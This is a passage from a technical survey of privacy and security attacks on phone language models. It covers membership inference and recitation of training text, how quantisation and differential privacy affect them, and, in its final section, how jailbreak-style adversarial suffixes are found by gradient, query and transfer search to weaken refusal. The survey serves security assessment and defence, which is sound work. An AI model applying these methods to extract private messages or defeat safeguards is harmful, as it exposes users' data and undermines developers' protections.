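Carlini and colleagues used 64 to 256 reference models per attack and found little benefit beyond 64. Hayes and colleagues settled on 128 after finding that doubling the number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. They trained over 4,000 models in all. Each of their 140-million-parameter models needs about 2.8 billion tokens of training text, under a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. By the same rule, a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 21 times as many tokens, and each token takes about 21 times as much computation, so training a single reference model would take roughly 460 times the computation. Makers of small models often train them on far more text than this rule suggests, which increases the computation further. Nearly no one except the maker of a phone's base model could therefore run the full attack on it.

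RMIA (the robust membership inference attack) may be a better choice when fewer reference models are available. It compares the target model's result with the average of the reference models' results, then checks whether the candidate text stands out from a large set of other texts. On the 140-million-parameter model, RMIA had an AUC of 64.3% with four reference models, against 59.4% for LiRA, but LiRA did better with 64 reference models.

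Adapters take much less computation to imitate. If the attacker has the base model, each reference model is another small adapter, trained on perhaps a few thousand messages, and the attacker could probably train dozens on a rented server. Using the base model itself as the only reference takes even less computation. *PrivLM-Bench* (2023) does this for GPT-2-type models, scoring each text by its likelihood under the fine-tuned model relative to its likelihood under the original one. An attacker who finds an adapter stored beside its base model can make this comparison by running the model with and without the adapter.

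Suitable data for training reference models may be harder to get than computing power. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on news summaries and attacked it with one reference model at a time. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 18.9% of members when the reference model was trained on other summaries from the same collection and news categories. It identified just under 5% when those summaries covered other topics or came from another collection, and 4.2% when the reference was the untuned base model. An attack using the loss alone identified 3.5%, and the neighbourhood comparison, which needs no reference data, identified 8.3%. The source of the reference data matters more than the exact texts. On image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues' attack worked equally well when the reference data did not overlap with the target's training data, but it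 identified fewer members when the reference data came from a different source. An attacker targeting an adapter trained on one person's messages can find other people's messages easily enough, but these may differ in language, topics and habits.

The reference models don't have to run on the phone. The attack uses the target model only to compute its loss on each candidate text, which takes one pass, and an attacker who has copied the weights can do this on their own computer too. The reference models still take a lot of computation, but the attacker can rent the hardware and take as long as they like.

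### The access each attack needs

All of these attacks test a candidate text, so the attacker needs some idea of what the user wrote. None of them strictly needs the model's weights. An interface that returns token log-probabilities, which many papers call "grey-box", is enough if it includes the probabilities of the candidate's own tokens. An interface that returns only the few most likely next tokens leaves out the improbable ones that Min-k and Win-k rely on. An attacker who has the weights can compute all of these probabilities.

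| Attack | What the attacker must get from the target model | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average log-probability of the candidate's tokens | A threshold |
| Compression-corrected loss | The same | A compression program |
| Neighbourhood comparison | The same, for the candidate and about 100 altered copies | A model that proposes replacement words |
| Min-k and Win-k | The log-probability of each token separately | Good settings for $k$ and $w$ |
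| Comparison with the base model | Average log-probability of the candidate's tokens | The base model, or its log-probabilities |
| LiRA | The same | Data similar to the training data, and dozens of reference models |
| Label-only attacks | Generated text, often for thousands of requests | A model that measures similarity of meaning; for some attacks, known members and non-members |

### When an app returns only text

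Attacks that use only generated text are called label-only attacks. Older ones test robustness by altering the opening of the candidate text, for example by swapping neighbouring words, and checking whether the model's continuation still resembles the original. He et al. describe these attacks as highly effective on fine-tuning data, but on the base model Pythia-6.9B three versions had AUCs between 49% and 51%, where 50% is random guessing.

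Newer attacks estimate the missing probabilities. PETAL, by He and colleagues, feeds the model the true text up to each token and compares the meaning of the token it generates next with that of the real one. If the real token is "love", for example, the model probably gave it a higher probability if it generated "like" than if it generated "hate". PETAL converts similarity of meaning into a log-probability using a straight line fitted on an open model, where the attacker can measure both. The fitted slopes were similar on four open models (3.47 to 3.83), which suggests that the choice of open model matters little.

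PETAL uses only the first generated token each time because errors accumulate over a longer continuation. Given "Dinner moved to", a model might write "Friday" and continue from there, which shows little about whether it trained on the rest of the real message. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, make the same argument, and their attack also restarts from the true text at every word. Long continuations can still be useful if there are enough of them. The attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) compares whole generated passages with the original and tends to improve as the attacker generates more.

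If the model's answers are random, the attacker can ask for the next word many times and count. With $M$ samples $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_M$, the estimated probability of the real word $x_i$ is

$$\hat{p}(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} K(x_i,\hat{x}_j)$$

where, in the simplest version, $K$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Counting works well for common words and badly for rare ones. A word with a log-probability of −1 comes up in about 37 of 100 samples, but one with −7 comes up about once in 1,100, so 100 samples will most likely miss it. The attacker then cannot distinguish −7 from −10. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, therefore give partial credit for words with a similar meaning. This makes the estimates steadier, but it probably also blurs the difference between one surname and another, which may be what identifies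 a private message.

Niu and colleagues also put other texts in front of the candidate. They estimate its average log-probability three times: after known non-members, after known members, and on its own. The score is

$$\frac{\widehat{LL}_{\text{non}} - \widehat{LL}_{\text{mem}}}{\widehat{LL}_{0}}$$

and a higher value suggests membership, because unfamiliar text in front tends to lower a member's probability more than a non-member's. Their attack caught an average of 42% of members at 5% false positives on three cloud models, GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. That figure says little about membership, though, because the test has the same flaw as WikiMIA: its members are about events from 2015 and 2016 and its non-members about events from 2025. Putting 2025 texts in front of another 2025 text may simply make it easier to predict, and this would produce the same pattern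 even if the model had trained on neither group.

On a phone, the number of requests is also an obstacle. Testing a single 32-word text with 100 samples per word in three contexts takes 9,600 requests, or 2 hours and 40 minutes at one request per second. That is close to the 10,000 queries that Nayan and colleagues expect to raise a device's power consumption noticeably. With 10 samples per word, the number Niu and colleagues used for the cloud models to save money, the test takes 16 minutes, but the estimates are rougher. The app must also let the attacker ask for a continuation, and one that only summarises notifications offers no obvious way to do this. If the model always picks its most likely word, repeating a request adds no information. Limiting an app's output to text therefore makes membership inference slower and less precise, but does not rule it out.

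### Making a model recite its training text

In verbatim extraction, the attacker gives the model the beginning of a training text and tries to make it produce the rest. This is a more serious breach than membership inference because the attacker obtains content they did not have, such as an account number. It can also require less access, since extraction works through an ordinary text interface, while the standard membership scores require token probabilities (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026, *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*).

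Hayes and colleagues found that an attacker can detect a text's membership even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce the text. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The team then calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the correct next 50. Even for the most extractable member, the chance was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. LiRA can detect the slight increase in these texts' probability caused by training, but the increase was far too small to make the model likely to reproduce them.

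A model can also recite training data that a membership test fails to detect. Kapelinski and Kreutz planted 100 invented business emails, each repeated 3 to 100 times, in the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.2 1B. Before compression, the model recited the secret reference number from about 30% of them. Yet a simplified LiRA with a single reference model detected none of the planted emails at 1% false positives when the non-members were real emails. With only 91 non-members, the 1% limit allowed no false positives, so one very predictable non-member email could have pushed the threshold above every member's score. A failed membership test is therefore poor evidence that a model will not recite its training data, and an assessor should test for recitation separately.

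## Membership inference on small, compressed and fine-tuned models

A phone's language model is usually trained twice. Its maker first pretrains it on mostly public text, then the maker or an app developer fine-tunes it for a particular job. Membership inference mostly fails on the pretraining data but often succeeds on the fine-tuning data, which is smaller and repeated more often during training. None of the measurements were made on a phone, but this matters little for an attack that runs on a copy of the weights.

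### Pretraining data

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Members came from the training portion of the Pile, a public text collection, and non-members from its test portion. Across the whole collection, the best AUC was 55.8% for the largest model and 51.1% for the 160-million-parameter one. Of the seven individual sources tested, only computer code from GitHub gave an AUC above 60%. However, the only reference model in these tests was an existing model with different training data. The attacks could have failed because they were weak or because the models carried no sign of which texts they were trained on.

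Hayes and colleagues tried a much stronger attack, LiRA with 128 reference models, on GPT-2-style models. They had trained each model with one pass over web text, using 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 59.2% | 69.9% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 54.7% | 65.4% | 55.3% |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 70%. The AUC showed no steady trend with size, perhaps because the larger models trained on more text. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack identified more members in the larger models. These results suggest that a small model leaks less than a large one trained on the same data, but not necessarily if the small model also trains on less data.

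Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. The attack's AUC against a 44-million-parameter model was 62.0% after one pass over its data, but 74.4% after two passes over half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 57.3% after the first pass to 79.7% after the tenth. These gains came mostly at high false-positive rates. At very low rates, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

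The test closest to a phone's base model uses OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters and about 4,000 pretraining tokens per parameter. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training, replacing some of the data with documents of their own. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, had published the original model, so the team could compare two models whose training data differed only in those replacements. This gave them a better reference model than any real attacker has.

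Among the 4,832 pairs that were new to the model and that the team inserted only once, insertion raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but gains varied so much between documents that they were seldom enough to identify a particular document as a member. The attack had an AUC of 76.7% but caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, or 8.8% after an adjustment for how noisy each document's score was. If one candidate in 500 were a member, fewer than one in 100 of the documents the attack flagged without that adjustment would be members.

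A real attacker would do worse. Without a reference model, the loss attack had an AUC of 51.9% and Min-k had 52.7%, and no such attack caught more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Using the public version of the model from before the final training stage as the reference gave an AUC of 60.3%. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order gave 74.5%, but training one requires the exact training data, which makers of phone models rarely publish.

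Some texts are much easier to detect than others. With the ideal reference model and a separate threshold for each type of text, the attack detected 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. These rates are imprecise because each threshold depends on only a few non-members. Private messages are also short and often formulaic, so they may be closer to the posts than to the papers. Detection also increased with repetition, from 14% of papers inserted twice to 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times.

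Further training weakens the effect without removing it. By the end of the stage, documents inserted during its first sixth kept at most 21% of their initial gain. Fine-tuning the model into a chat assistant afterwards left 89% of the average effect, so a model's chat behaviour is not evidence that its pretraining data has become harder to detect.

Testing many documents together works far better than testing one, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had argued. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the earlier public version as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. A publisher with hundreds of articles, and similar articles known not to be in the training data, can therefore test for membership much more reliably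 than someone with a single letter.

### Attacks that succeed for the wrong reason

The difference in dates that makes WikiMIA unreliable also inflates the scores of attacks that do use the model. Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the members dated from before March 2020. The AUC of the same reference-model attack on the same 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 57.9% to 79.6%. On average, 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in the new articles also occurred in the training data, compared with over 30% for ordinary non-members.

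Both dates and phrase overlap can affect the AUC. When Duan and colleagues kept the original period but selected GitHub non-members that shared few phrases with the training data, the best AUC rose from 69.0% to 90.8%.

Even careful cleaning can make members and non-members differ. Researchers often remove test documents that also occur in the training data, so that the non-members include no members. In their CheckMIABench paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a rare document that exists in two copies. If both copies are in the training set, deduplication there removes one, but if both are in the test set, both stay. They cite a word-counting classifier that reached an AUC of up to 86% on parts of the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built this way.

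Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can also give false positives. Banaei and colleagues' modified model became better at predicting scientific papers that were in neither model's training data, because it had trained on other scientific papers. For papers, this general improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of membership. Someone checking whether a company's adapter trained on their emails could therefore get a positive result even if it trained only on similar emails from other people. Running the same comparison on similar texts that are certainly non-members corrects for this.

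An attack can also miss text that was in the training data if the attacker doesn't have the exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in known members with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, the loss attack flagged only 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. An attacker who only partly remembers a message may therefore conclude that the model never trained on it, even though the original and its private content are in the training data.

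### Fine-tuned models

Membership inference is much easier on fine-tuned models. Arkhmammadova and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters for two epochs on each of three data sets of Wikipedia text and news. They tested six attacks on 350 members and 350 non-members, each 32 tokens long. The table shows results for Min-k and their own attack, Win-k, on the Wikipedia data set, WikiText. The last two columns show the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate.

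| Model | AUC, Min-k | AUC, Win-k | Caught, Min-k | Caught, Win-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 125M | 63.6% | 65.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| MobileLLM 350M | 63.9% | 64.1% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| MobileLLM 600M | 85.3% | 77.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 76.0% | 76.3% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Pythia 70M | 74.6% | 75.1% | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 77.6% | 78.9% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 96.0% | 96.0% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
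| Pythia 1B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 75.4% | 70.3% |

In a check on the 160-million-parameter Pythia before any fine-tuning, Win-k had an AUC close to 50% on XSum, one of the news data sets. Its later success therefore came from the fine-tuning, not from a difference between the two groups of texts.

Larger models in the same family were mostly easier to attack, but the family mattered just as much. The attack AUC was 96% for Pythia 410M but only 64% for MobileLLM 350M, which comes from a family designed for phones. All eight models had the same number of passes and the same training settings, which may not suit them equally well, so MobileLLM may have learned less from the new texts. The gap therefore doesn't show that MobileLLM protects its data better. A fair comparison would fine-tune the models until they all performed equally well on their task.

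Again, a high AUC does not mean that an attack can identify many members with few false positives. On XSum, Win-k reached an AUC of 95.5% against Pythia 1B but caught only 17.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On the same data set, a simpler attack that compares a text's loss with that of its lowercase version caught more members than Win-k on four of the eight models.

Win-k's advantage over Min-k is less certain than the researchers suggest. Across the 24 combinations of model and data set, Win-k had the higher AUC in 15, tied in two and lost in seven, five of them on MobileLLM. Its largest lead was 2.2 percentage points, and its largest deficit was 8.1. With 350 members and 350 non-members, an AUC near 65% has a standard error of about two points, although comparing two attacks on the same texts is somewhat more precise.

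Reporting only the best settings also favours Win-k. The paper lists ten values of $k$ and ten window sizes, so Win-k had up to 100 chances to get a lucky result and Min-k had only ten. Yet Win-k sometimes scored below Min-k, which should be impossible if the search included a window of one token, as it reportedly did, because that setting makes the two methods identical. The actual search was probably narrower than the paper describes. The broader finding that small fine-tuned models leak membership still holds, since Min-k and even the plain loss attack also worked on most of them.

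An attacker who has the base model can do better still. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) slides windows of several sizes along the text and compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's in each window. Each comparison yields a yes-or-no vote, and the score is the share of votes for membership. Averaged over eleven data sets, the attack had an AUC of 83.9% and identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75.4% and 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

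They explain this using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 10,000 educational texts. Fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, so about 84% of the improvement on members was general learning about the subject. The largest improvements were on technical terms, which occur in both groups and can dominate an average. A vote limits how much any one term can contribute. This may also partly explain why windows help Win-k.

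### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantisation can erase some of what a model memorised during fine-tuning, but how much it erases depends heavily on the method. Kapelinski and Kreutz compared several methods on models fine-tuned with their 100 planted emails. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, rounds the weights based only on the weights themselves. Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text through the model and use the results to decide how to round. In three training runs of Llama 3.2 1B, the 16-bit model reproduced 30.3% of the planted secrets, the Q4_K_M version 5.3%, and the AWQ and GPTQ versions none.

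The next table shows the share of secrets that other models recited. For Llama 3.2 1B, it shows the average over five runs. The results for the fully fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, and those in the last row, each come from a single run.

| Model and training | 16-bit | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, all weights | 30.3% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, all weights | 26.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
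| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all weights | 30.3% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | 28.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA with ten times the learning rate | 30.0% | 25.0% | 7.0% |

To reproduce a secret, the model has to get every token right, and it assigns lower probability to the tokens of a random reference number than to the standard phrases around it. In Llama 3.2 1B, the most likely token had an average probability of 71% where the model recalled a secret, but over 99.9% in the surrounding template. AWQ's rounding changed the most likely token in 78% of the recall positions and Q4_K_M's in 48%, but the rounding changed almost nothing in the template. However, AWQ also raised this small model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on new emails by 12.3%, compared with 4.7% for Q4_K_M.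 At 7 billion parameters, AWQ raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

Tests using emails repeated up to 100 times overstate the ordinary risk. Kapelinski and Kreutz also tested real phone numbers, email addresses and similar details that occurred at most three times in the training emails. The 16-bit 7-billion-parameter model completed 10% of them correctly, but it also completed 5% of comparable details from emails outside the training data, presumably by guessing. With AWQ, the rates were 4% and 3%.

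These percentages do not necessarily apply to a particular phone. Apple, for example, produces its 2-bit weights by simulating the rounding during training, a method Kapelinski and Kreutz did not test. Quantisation also does not protect the original 16-bit model, so anyone who obtains it can still extract the secrets.

### Why recitation and membership results disagree

After AWQ stopped the model from reciting the planted emails, Min-k still distinguished them from non-members with an AUC of 97%. This is possible because membership inference only requires members to score higher than non-members. AWQ reduced the planted emails' average token log-probability from −0.03 to −6.12, which was low enough to prevent recitation, but the non-members scored even lower, at about −9.15. These non-members were artificial texts deliberately unlike the training data.

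Kapelinski and Kreutz then used real emails from outside the training data as non-members. These averaged −3.49, well above the planted emails, and the AUC on the AWQ model fell to 22%, meaning the attack ranked most members below non-members. The choice of non-members also mattered without compression. The simplified LiRA missed every planted email when the non-members were real emails, but caught them all when the non-members were artificial texts.

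The test with real emails isn't entirely fair either, because planted emails contain random numbers, to which any model assigns low probability. They might therefore score lower than ordinary emails even if the model had never trained on them. A better test would hold back some emails made from the same template and use those as non-members. The experiment is good evidence that AWQ reduces recitation, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of membership inference after compression.

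Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, address membership directly, and ask about the best possible attack instead of any particular one. Rounding leaves only a finite number of possible models, and training in effect selects one of them. If the best of these models is clearly better than the rest, removing one text from the training data is unlikely to change the selection, so the result reveals little about that text. They measure this with

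$$r = \frac{1}{2}\min_{k>1}\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_k-\ell_1]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_k-\ell_1)}$$

where $\ell_1$ is the loss of the best rounded model on a random text and $\ell_k$ that of the $k$-th best. Under their assumptions, the best attack's advantage over guessing falls at least roughly as fast as $e^{-nr}$ as the number of training texts $n$ grows. The theorem holds only in the limit of large data sets and gives no success rate for a real model, so they use $r$ to rank quantisation methods.

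The ranking held up in their tests. On very small networks, where they could estimate the best attack's success directly, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, and the 4-bit and 5-bit versions were the least secure. They also fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B with LoRA on descriptions of molecules, for ten passes over about 10,000 examples. The methods with the highest $r$ were again the hardest to attack, including with LiRA using 35 reference models.

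In tests on small classifiers of molecular properties, rounding the weights to 2 bits or more preserved performance but did not improve security. Rounding to about 1.58 bits, where each weight is −1, 0 or 1, improved security but reduced performance by about 10%. These classifiers are not language models, but the results are a reason not to count the 4-bit weights of a model on a phone as a defence against membership inference.

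### Adapters and training on the phone

In Kapelinski and Kreutz's tests, LoRA models trained at the standard learning rate recited no secrets after either 4-bit method was applied, but each adapter had been merged into the base model before rounding. An adapter often changes a weight by less than the distance between two neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding the merged weight can erase the change. If a phone keeps the adapter as a separate file at higher precision, the merged weights are never rounded and the adapter's changes survive. The 16-bit results, where LoRA models recited 23% to 28% of the secrets, may be a better guide for such phones.

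None of these experiments used an adapter trained on one phone user's own messages. Such training would probably make an attack easier, but the attacker first has to obtain the adapter. Someone who can copy it from the phone's private storage can perhaps copy the messages too. Membership inference adds more to the risk when the adapter leaves the phone, for example in a backup or as part of shared training.

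Federated training is the main form of shared training. In the process described in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, each device updates a model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a server, which combines them and returns the result. The server may receive changes computed from a single person's texts, which should be easier to attack than a model trained on everyone's. If the phones encrypt their updates so that the server can recover only their sum, the server loses this advantage. The review's 92% figure comes from motion-sensor models and does not apply to federated language models.

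### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits what any membership attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A training method $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one text and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, an attack's true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$, which is normally tiny. At a 1% false-positive rate, no attack can identify more than about 2.7% of members if $\varepsilon=1$, or about 55% if $\varepsilon=4$. Above about $\varepsilon=4.6$, there is no limit at that false-positive rate. Real attacks may fall well below these limits, but a developer who advertises "differential privacy" with a large $\varepsilon$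 guarantees very little protection.

At each training step, the usual method computes the gradient for each text separately, shrinks it if it exceeds a maximum length, adds up the gradients and adds random noise before adjusting the weights. This reduces accuracy because the noise obscures what the texts have in common and the shrinking limits what the model can learn from unusual texts. Larger batches help because they spread the same added noise over more texts, so the average gradient for 3,200 texts has 100 times less noise than the average for 32. A phone with a few hundred messages can't use batches as large as a company with millions of texts can, so a personal adapter would probably lose more accuracy.

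The extra computation comes from handling each text's gradient separately, which takes more memory and time than computing one gradient for the whole batch. LoRA greatly reduces both, because each text's gradient then covers only the adapter's weights. The finished model runs as fast as any other, so the phone does extra work only if the model is trained there.

Kapelinski and Kreutz say that differential privacy may reduce a phone model's accuracy, but they don't say by how much. The loss depends on $\varepsilon$, the data and the batch size. They cite their companion study of models fine-tuned on security records, which suggests a less demanding alternative. In that study, most of the reduction in memorisation credited to differential privacy came from making fewer training updates. Replacing identifiers with pseudonyms reduced the identifiers' exposure by 40% to 61%, though without a formal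 guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one text. If it covers single messages, a phone number that appears in ten of them is protected only by an $\varepsilon$ ten times as large. A developer could instead protect everything a person wrote, which makes sense for a model trained on many people's messages. But an adapter trained on one person's messages would then have to be nearly the same whoever owned the phone, so there would be little point in training it.

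## How adversarial inputs reach a phone model and what access they need

An adversarial input is text chosen to make a model do something its developer or user did not intend. The attacker must find text that works and deliver it to the model, and the two steps need different kinds of access. Delivery is trivial when the attacker is the phone's owner and wants an answer the model would normally refuse to give. A stranger has to put the text in a message, a web page or something else that the phone will pass to the model.

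### Finding the text as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original text, $A(x)$ the set of altered versions the attacker is willing to use, and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} \log p(y \mid x')$$

For a language model, $y$ is often the opening of a compliant answer, because a model that starts by agreeing usually continues to comply. The set $A(x)$ might allow only changes that preserve the meaning, or only a few tokens added to the end of the original input.

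Suppose a phone's message filter gives each text a spam score and hides anything that scores 0.50 or more. A café's message, "Free coffee for members, claim yours today", scores 0.80. The filter computes the score from an internal sum $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so 0.80 corresponds to $z = 1.39$ and the threshold to $z = 0$. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" lowers $z$ by 0.9, and replacing "claim" with "collect" lowers it by 0.7. Neither change is enough alone, since the first gives a score of 0.62 and the second 0.67. Together they lower the score to 0.45, and the message reaches the inbox with its meaning unchanged.

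If each of the seven words has five acceptable substitutes, there are 279,936 versions of the message. A greedy search first tries the 35 single substitutions, keeps the best, and then tries the 30 substitutions for the other six words. This finds the pair above in 65 tests, though it can miss substitutions that only help in combination.

Apple's real message filters work in a similar way. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, extracted them from Apple's system software. The US-English filter labels a message promotional only if its score reaches 0.85, and no fixed rule checks messages that score lower. The Indian-English filter labelled all 20 test messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters changed its label on 13. The researchers ran this test with desktop software. These filters are small classifiers that cannot write text, but a remote attacker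 has the same access to them as to an assistant that reads messages, because in both cases the attacker can only send text. The filters also labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered phishing messages as ordinary transactions, so a fraudster might not need an adversarial input.

### Why words are harder to search than pixels

In an image, an attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121, and the result is still a valid image in which nobody will notice the difference. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, so the attacker can adjust them all slightly and repeat. Text has no such small step from "free" to "complimentary", because a point halfway between two tokens' vectors usually corresponds to no token that the attacker could type.

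The gradient can still suggest which tokens to try. Let $L$ be the loss (the negative log-probability of the target output), $g_i$ its gradient at position $i$, $e_{x_i}$ the vector of the current token and $e_v$ that of a possible replacement. The swap changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot g_i$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give $g_i$ for every position, and the attacker can then score the whole vocabulary with little extra computation. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so many swaps that look promising turn out to be useless. The attacker therefore runs the model on a shortlist, keeps the swap that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process from the new text. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 3 million possible single swaps at each step and about $10^{103}$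 possible texts, so the search is not guaranteed to find the best one.

### Three ways to search

An attacker with the weights can use this gradient-guided method. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports using it to find a 20-token ending for requests to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The search ran for 500 steps of 512 trial swaps each, which took three hours on four A100 data-centre chips. The researchers optimised the ending on 24 requests together and tested it on 426 others. An attack on a stranger's phone needs to generalise in this way, because the attacker usually doesn't know what instructions and other text the app will place around the message.

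Without the weights, an attacker can search by repeated queries. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary version, which starts with short phrases, runs the model on each, keeps those that come closest to the goal, then recombines and randomly alters them. The attacker needs only the model's output, but may learn little from it about whether the search is making progress. If the café can see only whether its message reached the inbox, replacing "free" with "complimentary" appears to achieve nothing, even though the score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.62.

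Queries to a phone's language model are also slow. At five seconds per answer, the 128,000 candidates in one search that Nguyen and colleagues tested would take more than seven days. Classifiers are much faster. Apple's text-based message filters took 13 to 52 milliseconds per message on a virtual iPhone, so the same number of candidates would take under two hours. On Android, AICore, the system service that runs Gemini Nano, limits how many requests each app can make, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. An attacker can get around some of these limits on speed and requests by using several phones of their own.

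The third method is transfer, in which the attacker optimises the text on a similar model and hopes that it also works on the target. The similar model may be public, as Gemma 4 is for Gemini Nano 4. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on iOS apps that instead used the models in the same apps' Android versions, and another that trained a substitute on an Android app's answers to many queries.

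Adversarial suffixes transfer unevenly between small language models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama. Llama was the harder of the two to attack, which suggests that attackers should optimise on the more resistant model, although one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

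Ball and colleagues relate transfer to the model's "refusal direction", the difference $v$ between its average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. If $a$ is the state after a plain request and $a'$ the state after the same request with the ending added, the ending's push away from refusal is

$$a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

Endings that pushed the model further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests they had not been optimised for. How closely the new request matched the original in subject mattered much less. A single ending can work on many requests, probably because it weakens refusal in general.

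| Method | Access to the target | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | Weights, or an exact copy of the model | Hours on data-centre chips for a model of 4 billion parameters | The attacker may not know the text the app adds |
| Repeated queries | Inputs and outputs | Up to many thousands of requests | Slow on a phone, and outputs may hide progress |
| Transfer | None during the search; a few queries help to check the result | A search on the similar model, plus training if the attacker builds a substitute | The text may not work on the target |

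Keeping the weights behind a system interface makes the first method harder but does not prevent adversarial inputs. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the security organisation RSAC, reports that optimised text got past the safeguards on Apple's on-device model for 76 of 100 random prompts, before Apple strengthened those safeguards in iOS 26.4.

### Searching on a server for a 4-bit model

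An attacker can search for adversarial inputs on a server because a model with the same weights gives almost the same probabilities for the same text on any machine. The victim's phone only has to process perhaps 20 more tokens. Agyemang and colleagues found identical copies of the Indian-English message filter in iPhone software, in iPad software and on their virtual iPhone. All three copies gave exactly the same outputs for the messages with invisible characters. Language models are slightly less predictable, because apps often pick tokens at random and different chips round their arithmetic differently.

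The gradients an attacker needs still exist when the weights are stored in 4 bits, because the rounded weights are fixed numbers and the output still changes smoothly as the input vectors change. However, the fast software for 4-bit arithmetic usually runs the model only forwards, so it can't compute them. Agnihotri and colleagues converted the 4-bit weights to 16-bit numbers without changing their values, searched for adversarial inputs on that copy, and tested the result on the real 4-bit model. If a phone also rounds the intermediate results, the gradients become less useful, because a small change in the input may then have no effect.

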